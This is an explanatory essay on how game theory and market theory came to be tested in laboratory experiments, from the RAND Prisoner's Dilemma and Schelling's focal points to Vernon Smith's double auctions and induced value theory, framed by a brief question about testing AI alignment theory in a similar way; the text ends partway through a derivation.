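# How game theory became testable in the laboratory, and what that suggests for testing AI alignment theory

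## What it takes to test a prediction of game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as his own, such as chess, auctions, wage negotiations and arms races. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. From 1950 on, mathematicians and economists tested it by giving people simple games with exact rules and comparing what they did with what the theory predicted. McKinney and Roth recall in *Experimental Economics* that the conventional wisdom was that a science of complex, naturally occurring systems had little to learn in a laboratory, and that as late as 1985 Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus wrote in their textbook that economists could not run controlled experiments as chemists do. By then economists had been running them for decades.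 Some predictions of game theory held up well in the laboratory, and others failed in ways that led theorists to revise them.

More recently, researchers in AI alignment have started to test their theories in a similar way. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and overseers intend. Whether the method works for alignment too depends on why it worked for games.

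### Two hunters

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and the payoff to each player from every combination of strategies. A full description also specifies who moves when and what each player knows when they move. A strategy is a plan for every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play may never reach.

Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much a player values each outcome. In the simplest case, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, the numbers only rank the outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. When chance is involved, the distances between the numbers also matter, because players compare averages weighted by probability. Utility is not the same as money. A person who feels guilty about taking ten dollars from a partner values that outcome less than a person who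 feels no guilt. Much of the difficulty in testing game theory arises because the theory takes utilities as given, while an experimenter can observe only dollars.

A small game shows how the predictions work. The story comes from Rousseau, and the payoffs from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hunt stag or hare. A stag takes two hunters. Anyone can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's payoffs are:

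| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Neither choice is a dominant strategy, meaning one that pays more than any alternative whatever the other player does. Stag is better against stag, and hare is better against hare. (If a hare were worth 5, hunting hare would be dominant and there would be nothing left to discuss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game of all, both players have a dominant strategy and both end up worse off for using it.)

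When a game has no dominant strategies, theorists turn to Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only his own. If both hunters hunt stag, one who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so this is an equilibrium. If both hunt hare, one who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, so this is also an equilibrium. If one hunts stag and the other hare, either would do better by switching alone, so this is not an equilibrium.

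Which of the two should a hunter expect? Let *p* be the probability that the other hunts stag. Hunting stag then pays 4*p* on average and hunting hare pays 3 for certain, so stag is worth choosing only if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and puts the chances at one half, expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare. Skyrms's conclusion is that rational players can reach the better equilibrium, but only with some measure of trust. (At exactly 3/4 a hunter is indifferent. This gives a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random and pick stag three times in four. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if one allows such random, or "mixed", strategies.)

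Economists call the question of which equilibrium people will play "equilibrium selection." It matters for testing because two strangers behave as the theory predicts whether they both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Only a mismatch counts against the theory. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people choose between equilibria using information that the payoff table leaves out, such as the names of the options or a shared experience. That is plausible, but the prediction then depends on the players' culture rather than on the mathematics.

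The rules can sometimes remove the ambiguity. If one hunter, the leader, chooses first and the other, the follower, sees the choice, the game can be solved by backward induction, which starts from the last move. If the leader hunts stag, the follower gets 4 points for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare. If the leader hunts hare, the follower gets 0 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare. The leader can foresee that the follower will make the same choice he does, so he hunts stag and gets 4 points instead of 3. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the follower plans to hunt hare no matter what and the leader therefore hunts hare too. But it depends on the follower sticking to that plan even if the leader chooses stag, when doing so would lose him a point. Backward induction rules out such plans and leaves a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan is a best reply at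 every stage of the game, including stages that are never reached.

### Why every test is a joint test

Suppose an experimenter seats pairs of strangers at separate terminals, has them play the version with a leader and a follower, and pays them in dollars. Game theory predicts that both players will choose stag. Suppose, however, that one follower in five sees the leader choose stag and still chooses hare, earning a dollar less.

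Perhaps people do not choose their best reply even when it is obvious, and the equilibrium idea has failed. Or perhaps these followers did choose their best reply, but in a different game from the one the experimenter meant to give them. A follower who takes the hare finishes with 3 dollars against the leader's 0, and someone who likes to come out ahead may prefer that to a tie at 4. Some followers may also have misread the instructions, or the experimenter may have failed to control the conditions. For example, two of the supposed strangers may have been roommates with a grudge, or a difference of one dollar may have been too little to hold the players' attention.

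Vernon Smith (2002) argues in *Method in Experiment* that a hypothesis implies an observation only in combination with auxiliary assumptions: that the payments are adequate, that the subjects are suitable and have had time to learn, and that the instructions are clear. If the predicted observation fails to appear, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and Smith shows that it also arises in physics with the example of Walter Kaufmann, a skilled experimenter whose measurements of fast electrons contradicted special relativity in the year Einstein published it. Einstein conceded that the calculations were correct and that the deviations were larger than the experiment's known errors, but he declined to say whether the theory or the apparatus was at fault until there were more varied observations.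 Alfred Bucherer then improved the apparatus and got results that supported Einstein.

When an experiment in economics contradicts a prediction, critics usually object that the stakes were too small. The experimenter can repeat the test with payments ten times larger, but if the prediction fails again, a determined critic can ask for a hundred times, and so on without limit. If the prediction succeeds at some multiple, the experimenter has found that multiple by trial, since the theory didn't specify it. Smith concludes that the hypothesis then had no predictive content. This seems too strong, because it is still informative to learn that a prediction holds above a certain stake. Consistent with this, Smith himself advises experimenters to vary the payments and theorists to model the effort of deciding, so that the theory also predicts the effect of stakes.

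The assumption about players' motives is the hardest to specify. If utilities can include fairness, spite or guilt, a theorist can explain away any failed prediction by changing the utilities afterwards, and critics have long complained that this leaves game theory empty. Assuming that players care only about money makes the theory testable, but a failed prediction may then refute only that assumption. Experimenters developed a partial remedy called induced value, in which they create subjects' preferences by paying them on a known schedule.

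Outside the laboratory, a prediction can also fail because the analyst guessed wrong about which game people are playing. *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* (Crawford, 2001) bases much of its case for experiments on this problem. Predictions in game theory are very sensitive to details such as the order of moves and who knows what, and researchers can seldom observe those details in the field. In the example of the two hunters, letting one go first was enough to turn two pure equilibria into a single prediction. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the rules and so at least knows what they are.

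Control also lets researchers separate explanations that predict the same behavior. When people take turns making offers over a shrinking sum of money, they regularly depart from what backward induction predicts. They may care about fairness, or they may not be reasoning backward. To tell these apart, Crawford reports, Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon had some subjects bargain with a computer that played the equilibrium strategy, on the view that nobody needs to be fair to a computer. They also hid the sum at stake in each round until the subject asked to see it, which was free, and recorded the order of the requests. Someone who reasons backward looks at the last round first. Untrained subjects mostly did not, and limited reasoning explained more of the departures than earlier studies of choices alone had suggested. This estimate has an auxiliary assumption of its own, that people stop caring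 about fairness when they bargain with a computer.

A successful prediction is ambiguous as well, and Smith has a neat demonstration from auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. Say a bidder values the item at *v*, and let *G(b)* be his estimate of the chance that a bid of *b* wins. One theory has him choose *b* to maximise

(*v* − *b*)^*r* × *G(b)*

where *r* lies between 0 and 1 and measures tolerance of risk, with 1 for a bidder who is indifferent to it. If there are *N* bidders with the same expectations, and their values are spread evenly over a range, then for all but the highest values the equilibrium bid is (*N* − 1)*v* / (*N* − 1 + *r*). With four bidders that is 75% of the item's value at *r* = 1 and about 86% at *r* = 0.5. Subjects do bid in proportion to their values, as the formula requires. But a bidder who is indifferent to risk and instead discounts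 his chances of winning, so that he maximises

(*v* − *b*) × *G(b)*^(1/*r*)

makes exactly the same bids, because this expression is just the earlier one raised to the power 1/*r*. No quantity of such bids could show which kind of bidder the subjects are.

These difficulties affect which tests are worth running. Larry Samuelson's *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (2004) discusses placing less weight on whether a theory predicts the exact outcome and more on whether behaviour moves as predicted when one feature of the game changes. Economists call such predictions comparative statics. For instance, cutting the value of a hare from 3 to 1 lowers the probability at which hunting stag becomes worthwhile from 3/4 to 1/4. If more subjects then hunt stag, clumsy instructions are a poor explanation, because both groups read the same ones. However, both versions have the same two pure equilibria,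 so the equilibrium idea by itself does not predict any shift. The prediction also needs an assumption about beliefs, roughly that subjects differ in how much they trust each other and that the new payoff does not make them less trusting.

### What experiments are for

Testing a theory is only one reason to run an experiment. In *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, Alvin Roth (1986) distinguishes three uses of experiments and expects most experiments to mix them.

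"Speaking to Theorists" covers experiments that test formal theories and help to modify them. Roth's own example is a bargaining experiment that he and Michael Malouf published in 1979. Pairs of subjects divided a stock of lottery tickets, and a subject with 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of winning his own prize. Each subject could only win his prize or miss it, so differences in attitude to risk did not matter, and a subject's utility was simply his share of the tickets. Nash's theory of bargaining and a broad class of related theories then predict an even split, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the bargainers know each other's prizes. When each knew only his own prize, agreements clustered tightly around an even split. But when both knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, many pairs gave extra tickets to the person with the smaller prize, to equalise what each could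 expect to win. Differences in attitude to risk could not explain this departure from the prediction, because the design had ruled them out.

In the second use, which Roth calls "Searching for Facts", experimenters look for regularities that no theory has predicted, and much of their discussion is with other experimenters. For example, they have studied markets in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. Smith noted in 2002 that after 45 years of this work, experimenters knew well how such markets settle into equilibrium, but nobody had yet built a satisfactory model of the process. The third use, "Whispering into the Ears of Princes", is advising policymakers. The US Federal Communications Commission commissioned experiments on its spectrum auctions before it held them.

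Researchers in AI alignment would like to do all of these things, and some of their theories already look like game theory. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write, answer questions and follow instructions. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out responses and the training procedure makes those with a high score, or reward, more likely. Formal alignment theory consists of mathematical claims about when an AI system will do what its overseers intend, and many of these claims concern players with strategies and payoffs. In the proposal called debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge who rewards the winner, and researchers hope that honest argument is the winning strategy.

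Formal alignment theory also predicts what agents will do under given incentives, so a test of it is also a joint test of the theory and its assumption about what the agents want. That assumption may be even less secure than the one in game theory experiments. An experimenter who offers a student four dollars can be fairly confident that the student wants them. A reward is a number that the training procedure uses to alter an AI system, and the trained system may not want reward, or anything at all. This report covers how economists made such predictions testable with people, and how much of their method researchers can repeat when the players are machines.

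## 1950 to 1960: The first experiments and the dispute over what they tested

Game theory suited the laboratory better than most of economics did. Nobody can rebuild a labour market in a room, but a game consists of its rules, so anyone who writes down the players, their moves, what they know and what they earn can have people play it. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, sees this as the reason why von Neumann and Morgenstern's book of 1944 set off a wave of experiments. The book also contained an exact theory of individual choice, expected utility theory, in which a person picks the gamble with the highest average utility. With both in hand, an experimenter could work out a prediction before anyone sat down to play. (Some early experiments needed no game theory. In 1948 the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin published a test of the older theory of competitive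 markets.)

Mathematicians at Princeton were already playing such games for fun. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls tea-time sessions of go and chess at which he, Nash and others also invented their own games. In one, "So Long, Sucker", a player has to form a coalition and then double-cross his partner to win. Nash once double-crossed John McCarthy, who was so furious that he used his few remaining moves to punish Nash. Nash objected that McCarthy could have predicted the double-cross with an easy calculation. As far as Shubik knows, none of them had formally considered running experiments at the time.

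### A hundred rounds for pennies

In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play the game below 100 times. They ran it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. The same two players faced each other throughout, and they communicated nothing except their choices. Payoffs are in pennies, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
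|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

In a single round, both players have a dominant strategy. Row does better with row 2 whether Column plays column 1 (0 instead of −1) or column 2 (1 instead of ½). Column does better with column 1 whether Row plays row 1 (2 instead of 1) or row 2 (½ instead of −1). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore row 2 and column 1, although both players would earn more from row 1 and column 2. This was the first Prisoner's Dilemma, though it got the name later, when the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better to confess whatever the other does.

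Playing 100 rounds doesn't change the prediction. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both players should use their dominant strategies. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so the same argument applies to round 99, and so on back to the start. Roth gives the resulting totals and what the players earned:

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in every round | $0.00 | $0.50 |
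| Actual earnings | $0.40 | $0.65 |
| Cooperation in every round | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Cooperation could have earned the pair an extra dollar, and they got 55 cents of it. Dresher and Flood had chosen a game with a low-paying equilibrium because they expected it to be a hard test. They concluded that people do not generally play Nash equilibria, and that a principle of splitting the difference would better explain games like this one. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) applied the same principle to bargains such as the sale of a used car. He also reported that people who repeat a game tend to start near one equilibrium and then look for a better one.

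Flood admitted that one pair of players is thin evidence, though Roth notes that experimenters have since found the same mixture of cooperation and conflict many times. The players were hardly naive, since one was the economist Armen Alchian and the other a mathematician, according to Econlib (2013). The mathematician tried to cooperate first and had to wait for Alchian to do the same. Econlib also repeats a rumour that the result upset Nash so much that he turned away from game theory. This is hard to reconcile with his record, since he helped to run game experiments two years later and published on bargaining in 1953.

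### Nash's objection

Nash commented to Flood that the experiment had not properly tested equilibrium theory, because the players were in effect playing one long game rather than 100 separate short ones. A strategy for the long game can include reactions to the other player's moves. The only exact equilibrium is still for Row always to play 2 and Column always to play 1. But Nash described another pair of strategies, in which Row plays 1 until Column plays 1 and then always plays 2, while Column plays 2 until Row plays 2 and then always plays 1.

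Two people with these plans cooperate for all 100 rounds. Row could gain half a penny by switching to row 2 in the last round, when Column has no time left to retaliate. If he switched in round 99, he would gain half a penny and lose it again in round 100. Column could gain at most one penny, also by switching in the last round. Each player therefore gives up about 1% of his earnings by sticking to the plan, which is why Nash called the plans "very nearly" an equilibrium. He added that they are an exact equilibrium if the players do not know when the game will stop. He thought nobody could be expected to reason backward through 100 rounds, so people should behave roughly as if the end were unknown, with a little aggression as it approached. He was surprised by how inefficient the two players had been in collecting the rewards.

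Nash also proposed a different experiment, in which opponents would rotate and nobody would learn the others' choices until all the trials were over. He predicted quite different results. Flood published Nash's comment with a note that he and Dresher would not change their interpretation.

Nash explained the results after seeing them, when it is easy to find an explanation that fits. But he also proposed an experiment that could prove his explanation wrong. If people cooperate because the other player can reward or punish them later, cooperation should fall when opponents rotate, whereas people who simply like to share the gains should also share them with a succession of strangers. Small stakes could not explain such a difference, since both groups would be playing for the same pennies. Later experimenters routinely varied how long the same players stayed together. Shubik, one of the theorists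 who followed up the early work with experiments, had a class of Yale seniors play six simple games. *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* (Shubik, 1962) reported that the results lent weight to Nash's non-cooperative equilibrium.

### Santa Monica, 1952

In the summer of 1952 the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored a two-month seminar on "The Design of Experiments in Decision Processes". The organisers held it in Santa Monica so that people from RAND could attend. Most of the resulting papers were theoretical, but Guala, in *Experimental economics, history of*, credits the seminar with introducing several later leaders of the field to the idea of experiments in economics.

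The most ambitious test of game theory there came from four mathematicians, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering. They studied games in which several players can form coalitions and must then divide what they win. Real negotiation allows too many moves for any theory to handle, so they simplified it to fit the theory. Players did not know who their opponents were and could only bid, accept, decline or counter-bid in a few set ways. They were paid in proportion to their winnings. The group compared the outcomes with several theories, including Nash equilibrium and the Shapley value, which assigns each player the average amount he adds to a group over all the orders in which the players might join it. Support for the theories was mixed.

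The paper ended by advising future experimenters not to keep the same players together, because they tend to treat a run of games as a single, more complicated game. Nash had made the same complaint about the RAND experiment. The paper also advised against symmetrical games, because players in them often settled on an equal division that seemed obviously fair.

A made-up example shows why symmetry is a problem. Suppose three players can share $6 if at least two of them agree. The Shapley value and the fair division are both $2 each, so an even split doesn't show which one the players were following. If player A has to be part of any agreement, the Shapley value becomes $4 for A and $1 for each of the others, and an even split would count against it. Roth points out that the advice about symmetry came from observation rather than theory. The four had noticed that a sense of fairness could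 outweigh the money, so that subjects were playing a different game from the one the experimenters had designed.

Another experiment at the seminar, by Hoffman, Festinger and Lawrence, had a similar result. In a review of *Decision Processes*, the volume of seminar papers, Suppes (1955) reports that subjects tended to shut out a player who had started with an advantage, even where they had no reason under game theory to refuse him as a partner. They did so more when the experimenters made the game seem more important, which was evidence against the hope that higher stakes would bring people's behavior closer to the theory.

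Suppes called the work of Kalisch and his colleagues "a worthy pioneering effort". But according to the biography *A Beautiful Mind*, in a passage reproduced in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015), the results undermined the designers' remaining confidence in game theory, and Milnor, one of the designers, lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction.

### Hats, coats and five-cent gambles

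Suppes had a sharper complaint about experiments that the psychologist W. K. Estes discussed at the seminar. Subjects repeatedly guessed which of two events would happen, such as which of two lights would flash, and they came to guess each light about as often as it flashed. This is a poor strategy. If the left light flashes 70% of the time, a person who always guesses left will be right 70% of the time, but one who guesses left only 70% of the time will be right just 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the subjects had nothing to lose, and Suppes asked whether they would still behave this way if they won or lost money. Estes suspected that subjects were unsure whether the flashes were random. His talk prompted Flood to run pilot experiments on this. In *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment*, Flood suggests that people try poorer options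 more often when they believe the situation may change. Suppes did not think the evidence settled the matter.

The question about money was ten years old by then. In 1931 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had asked a subject to make a long series of imaginary choices, such as between eight hats with eight shoes and six hats with nine shoes. From these answers he drew curves of equally attractive combinations, and they fitted closely. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman attacked the method in 1942. They suspected that a subject who did not know what he would choose in real life would, in entire good faith, make his answers systematic, so a close fit was no reassurance. "The responses are valueless because the subject cannot know how he would react," they wrote. Two economists, Rousseas and Hart, responded in 1951 with choices between plates of bacon and eggs, and specified that each subject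 was obliged to eat what he chose. (Roth suspects that nobody cooked any breakfasts.)

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee used real money. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they recruited ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen in 1949 and gave each a dollar per session to gamble with. A subject saw a hand of poker dice and could either pass or bet five cents that he would roll a better one. The experimenters told him the odds and varied the prize until he took the bet half the time, which they treated as indifference.

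This was enough to measure the utility of the prize. If passing has a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1, a subject who is indifferent to a prize *M* with a chance *p* of winning must satisfy

*p* × *u*(*M*) − (1 − *p*) = 0, so *u*(*M*) = (1 − *p*)/*p*

For a hand that a subject beats one time in six, *u*(*M*) is 5. Someone who cares only about average winnings would be indifferent at a prize of 25 cents. If a subject is indifferent only when the prize reaches 40 cents, then 40 cents is worth only five times as much to him as a nickel, and he is averse to risk. By repeating this at different odds, Mosteller and Nogee found seven points on each subject's utility curve. The students tended to avoid risk and the guardsmen to seek it, though one student's choices were too erratic to yield a curve.

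They then used the curves to predict which of a set of more complicated bets each subject would accept. The predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Game theory is stated in terms of utilities, but an experimenter sees only dollars, and this work made progress on that problem. Friedman had advised on the design, and using real stakes answered his earlier criticism, although Moscati found no reference to that criticism in the article or in the letters between them.

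Mosteller and Nogee assumed, however, that subjects judged each bet by its true odds. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, soon found that gamblers' subjective probabilities differ from the true ones. The equation then has two unknowns, the utility and the probability, and a single choice is not enough to determine both.

### What the payoff table leaves out

Thomas Schelling kept asking hypothetical questions and learned a good deal from them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes giving what he called an "unscientific sample" of respondents puzzles in which people have to match each other's choices without communicating. Asked to pick heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where and when they would meet someone in New York with no prior agreement, more than half chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon.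 He asked them in New Haven, whose residents may associate New York with its railway station. Schelling called such answers focal points. They stand out, and each person expects the other to notice that they do.

The same thing happened when interests conflicted. In one puzzle, two people each write down a claim to a share of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims add up to no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are a Nash equilibrium, including $99 and $1, so equilibrium theory hardly predicts anything. Yet 36 out of 40 people claimed $50. Fairness would explain this equally well, but it cannot explain the results of another puzzle, in which three people called A, B and C each write down the three letters in some order. If all three orders match, the person whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. Nine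 of the 12 people in A's position wrote ABC, as did 10 of the 12 in B's and 14 of the 16 in C's, even though that order gives C the least. At these rates, three strangers would agree on ABC about 55% of the time, compared with a 1 in 36 chance of agreeing on any order if they picked at random.

Wallis and Friedman's objection seems weaker here. Real money seems unlikely to make C abandon alphabetical order, since he gets nothing unless the others abandon it too. The more awkward implication for experimenters was that labels matter. Calling the players by colours instead of letters would leave the payoffs unchanged but remove the obvious answer.

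The psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker tried to control such influences. In experiments published in 1960, a buyer and a seller bargained over a price and a quantity, and each had a table showing his own profit from every possible agreement. The bargainers were anonymous to each other, so that likes and dislikes could not interfere. Siegel and Fouraker varied what the bargainers knew: in some pairs each knew only his own table, in others one knew both tables, and in others both did. The more the bargainers knew, the more often they agreed on the quantity that maximized their joint profit, and the more often they chose a price that gave them equal profits. As in the experiment by Roth and Malouf two decades later, people could aim at equality only when they knew what the other side would get.

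Siegel and Fouraker also had a better answer to the complaint about low stakes than simply paying more. Many of their pairs narrowly missed the best quantity. In the first set of tables a small miss cost very little, and Siegel and Fouraker suspected that subjects did not think the difference worth the risk of further bargaining. If so, a wider gap in payoff between the best agreement and its neighbours should bring more pairs to the best one. They drew up new tables with wider gaps, and the agreements clustered much more tightly. On this account, the stakes that matter are what a subject loses by a mistake, which can be very little even when the total payment is generous.

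### A slow reception

Nash, Schelling, Shubik and the German economist Reinhard Selten were among the early experimenters, and Roth thinks this was not a coincidence. Theorists could identify exactly which feature of a design had spoiled a test and predict what would happen without it. They also had theories to defend, but Nash's defence of equilibrium committed him to a prediction that others could check. Experiments also helped theory develop. Guala notes that Selten arrived at subgame perfection, the refinement that rules out plans a player would not carry out, during a larger experimental project.

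Most economists, including most of Morgenstern's colleagues at Princeton, paid little attention to game theory. When Shubik arrived there, only three other students attended Morgenstern's seminar on the subject. Jacob Viner, one of the department's stars, liked to ask how a theory that could not even solve chess could help with economic life, which is far more complicated. Economists also objected to the assumption in much early work that players could pass utility to one another like cash. Even von Neumann had doubts about Nash's equilibrium, the part of the theory that proved easiest to test. Shubik remembers suggesting to him on a train in 1952 that it could be useful in economics, and von Neumann replying that he did not particularly like it.

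Economists had believed since John Stuart Mill that their subject did not allow experiments, and as Moscati observes, few had the skills to run one, so psychologists and other outsiders did much of the work. Friedman had insisted on real choices in experiments and had encouraged Mosteller, but in the 1950s he was developing a view of economic method in which, by Guala's account, it did not matter whether models described individual decisions accurately, provided that they predicted aggregate outcomes. Economists who accepted this view had little reason to be interested in how two people at RAND had played a game for pennies.

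The method spread faster outside economics. The number of publications on game experiments rose from about 30 in 1960 to more than 90 a year by the end of the decade, many of them by social psychologists. Guyer and Rapoport (1972), in *2 × 2 games played once*, cite a bibliography of some 1,000 items. Economists and psychologists used different techniques, which Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, gave as the main reason some studies of the repeated game found much more cooperation than others.

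## 1948 to 1982: Paying subjects so that their motives are known

Economists took much of their technique for experiments on games from experiments on markets. A market with thirty traders is too complicated to write out as a payoff table, but testing a theory of markets raises the same problem as testing a theory of games. The theory predicts what people with certain preferences will do, so the experimenter has to know the subjects' preferences.

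In the theory of supply and demand, each buyer has a highest price he will pay and each seller a lowest price he will accept. The theory predicts that they will trade at the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Nobody can observe traders' limits in an ordinary market, so Chamberlin, whose classroom experiments predate the one at RAND, assigned them. He gave each student a card that made him a buyer or a seller of a single unit and stated his limit. The students then walked around the room and haggled, though no money changed hands. Because Chamberlin had written the cards, he could calculate the equilibrium exactly.

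Roth reports that students made more trades than the theory predicted in 42 of Chamberlin's 46 markets, and as many as predicted in the other four. The average price was below the predicted price in 39. Chamberlin had expected the theory to fail, because real deals are final and nobody can renegotiate when a better offer turns up. He also had to correct his 1933 book, which claimed that everyone who would trade at the equilibrium price would still find a partner when actual prices differed from it. In his classroom, some buyers found that every seller they could afford had already sold to someone else.

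Bergstrom (2004), in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, shows how a market can produce too many trades. Suppose 8 buyers value a unit at $40 and 16 value it at $20, while 16 sellers have a cost of $10 and 8 have a cost of $30. The equilibrium price is $20 and 16 units change hands, all from low-cost sellers. But if the $40 buyers meet the $30 sellers, and the $20 buyers meet the $10 sellers, all 24 pairs can trade profitably. Each trade then creates a gain of only $10, or $240 in total, whereas the 16 equilibrium trades create $320. The extra trades come from bad matching, and random pairing produces more than 16 trades over 98% of the time.

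Bergstrom also found out why Chamberlin never saw too few trades. If a market falls short of the equilibrium number, at least one buyer and one seller who would have traded at equilibrium are left over and could still profit by trading with each other. According to a footnote, Chamberlin found such a pair in four or five of his markets and ruled that they had traded at the midpoint of their limits. This procedure kept volume from being too low, but did not force it to be too high. When Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok ran similar markets in 31 classrooms, they often saw too many trades, but a few classrooms had too few. More than a third of the sessions with experienced traders had exactly the predicted number.

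### Smith's repeated auctions

Vernon Smith took part in Chamberlin's exercise as a graduate student at Harvard, where the students thought it rather silly. By 1955 he was teaching at Purdue University. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) quotes his account of lying awake at 3 a.m. that year and deciding that Chamberlin had chosen the wrong test. Smith thought that someone who wants to show that markets miss the equilibrium should use the kind of market most likely to reach it.

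Smith kept the cards but replaced the private haggling with a double auction, in which any buyer can call out a bid and any seller can call out an offer for everyone to hear. When someone accepts, the deal is binding and both traders drop out. He also repeated the market. After five to ten minutes he closed it and opened a new "day" of trading, in which everyone started again with the same card. Traders knew only their own limits and what they had heard.

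Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reports ten such markets. These are six of them:

| Market | Predicted price | Average price, first day | Average price, last day | Predicted trades per day | Trades, first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | $3.43 | $3.47 | $3.42 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 | 12 | 12 |
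| 7 | $3.40 | $2.12 | $3.34 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.12 | 7 | 8 |

Smith had expected the theory to fail again and could hardly believe the results. Prices in most markets moved towards the predicted equilibrium and bunched around it. A class of graduate students in economic theory came closest, with prices typically within 1% of equilibrium from the second day on.

Smith changed two things at once, so it is not obvious which one made the difference. He gave much of the credit to repetition, because he could not imagine a market reaching equilibrium unless traders learned from experience. Repetition does seem to explain the prices. In markets 6 and 7, sellers stood to gain far more than buyers and at first accepted low prices that still gave them a good profit. They then heard others get more later the same day, and held out for more the next day. But repetition cannot explain the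 number of trades, which in all ten markets was within one of the prediction on the first day, and was too low almost as often as it was too high. Chamberlin's excess trading had disappeared before traders had any earlier days to learn from, presumably because open bidding made it harder for a high-cost seller to find a buyer who had not heard a better offer.

Market 8 showed that the trading rules affected prices even when the cards did not change. Only sellers could call out prices, as in an ordinary shop. This favoured sellers on the first day, but buyers who had paid $2.80 then saw prices fall to $2.00 and refused high offers from then on. The price stayed below equilibrium until Smith let buyers call out bids.

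### Why a payment can replace a preference

In market 4, Smith gave all the sellers the same limit, $3.10. The equilibrium price was therefore $3.10, but the average price stayed at $3.32. Even after Smith gave the buyers new cards that lowered demand, the average price remained about 20 cents above equilibrium. Smith wrote that the sellers "presented a solid front".

At the equilibrium price these sellers would have made no profit. Smith had instructed them on their cards to sell at $3.10 if they had to, but an instruction does not make anyone want to do so. He ran the same market again with different people, paying them their profits in cash plus five cents for making a trade. By the third day, every trade was at exactly $3.10. This suggested that the cards alone had not given the earlier subjects the preferences he had assumed. But a single session with different people is weak evidence,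 and because Smith introduced the profits and the five cents together, it does not show which mattered.

Smith worked out the general method in seminars at Purdue between 1964 and 1967 and published it in 1976 as *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory*. The idea is to buy the goods back. A subject who acquires *q* units in the experiment can redeem them for an amount *R*(*q*) from the experimenter. If the market price is *p*, he takes home *R*(*q*) − *pq*. His utility for money is some function *U* that nobody can see, so he chooses *q* to maximise

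*U*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*U*′ × (*R*′(*q*) − *p*) = 0

The experimenter needs to assume only that the subject always prefers more money to less, so that *U*′ is positive. Dividing by *U*′ then leaves *R*′(*q*) = *p*, which means the subject should buy until the redemption value of one more unit equals the price. This condition doesn't depend on his utility function, so the experimenter knows his demand at every price without knowing anything else about him.

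Suppose a subject can redeem his first unit for $5, his second for $4 and his third for $3, and the price is $3.50:

| Units bought | Redemption value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9.00 | $7.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $12.00 | $10.50 | $1.50 |

The subject should buy two units whether he prefers $2.00 to $1.50 strongly or only slightly. Smith's method creates the preference that a test requires, rather than measuring the preferences people already have, as Mosteller and Nogee did.

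The derivation also assumes that buying takes no effort. If the price rises to $3.95, the second unit still brings a profit of five cents. But a subject has to follow the bidding and speak up to get it, and if he would pay eight cents to avoid the trouble, he will stop at one unit. In general, if avoiding the effort of one more trade is worth *e* to him, he buys until *R*′(*q*) = *p* + *e*. The experimenter then sees less demand than he thought he had created, and might take this as evidence against the theory of markets.

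He can repair this by multiplying all the rewards by some number *k*. The subject now buys until *k*(*R*′(*q*) − *p*) = *e*, or

*R*′(*q*) = *p* + *e*/*k*

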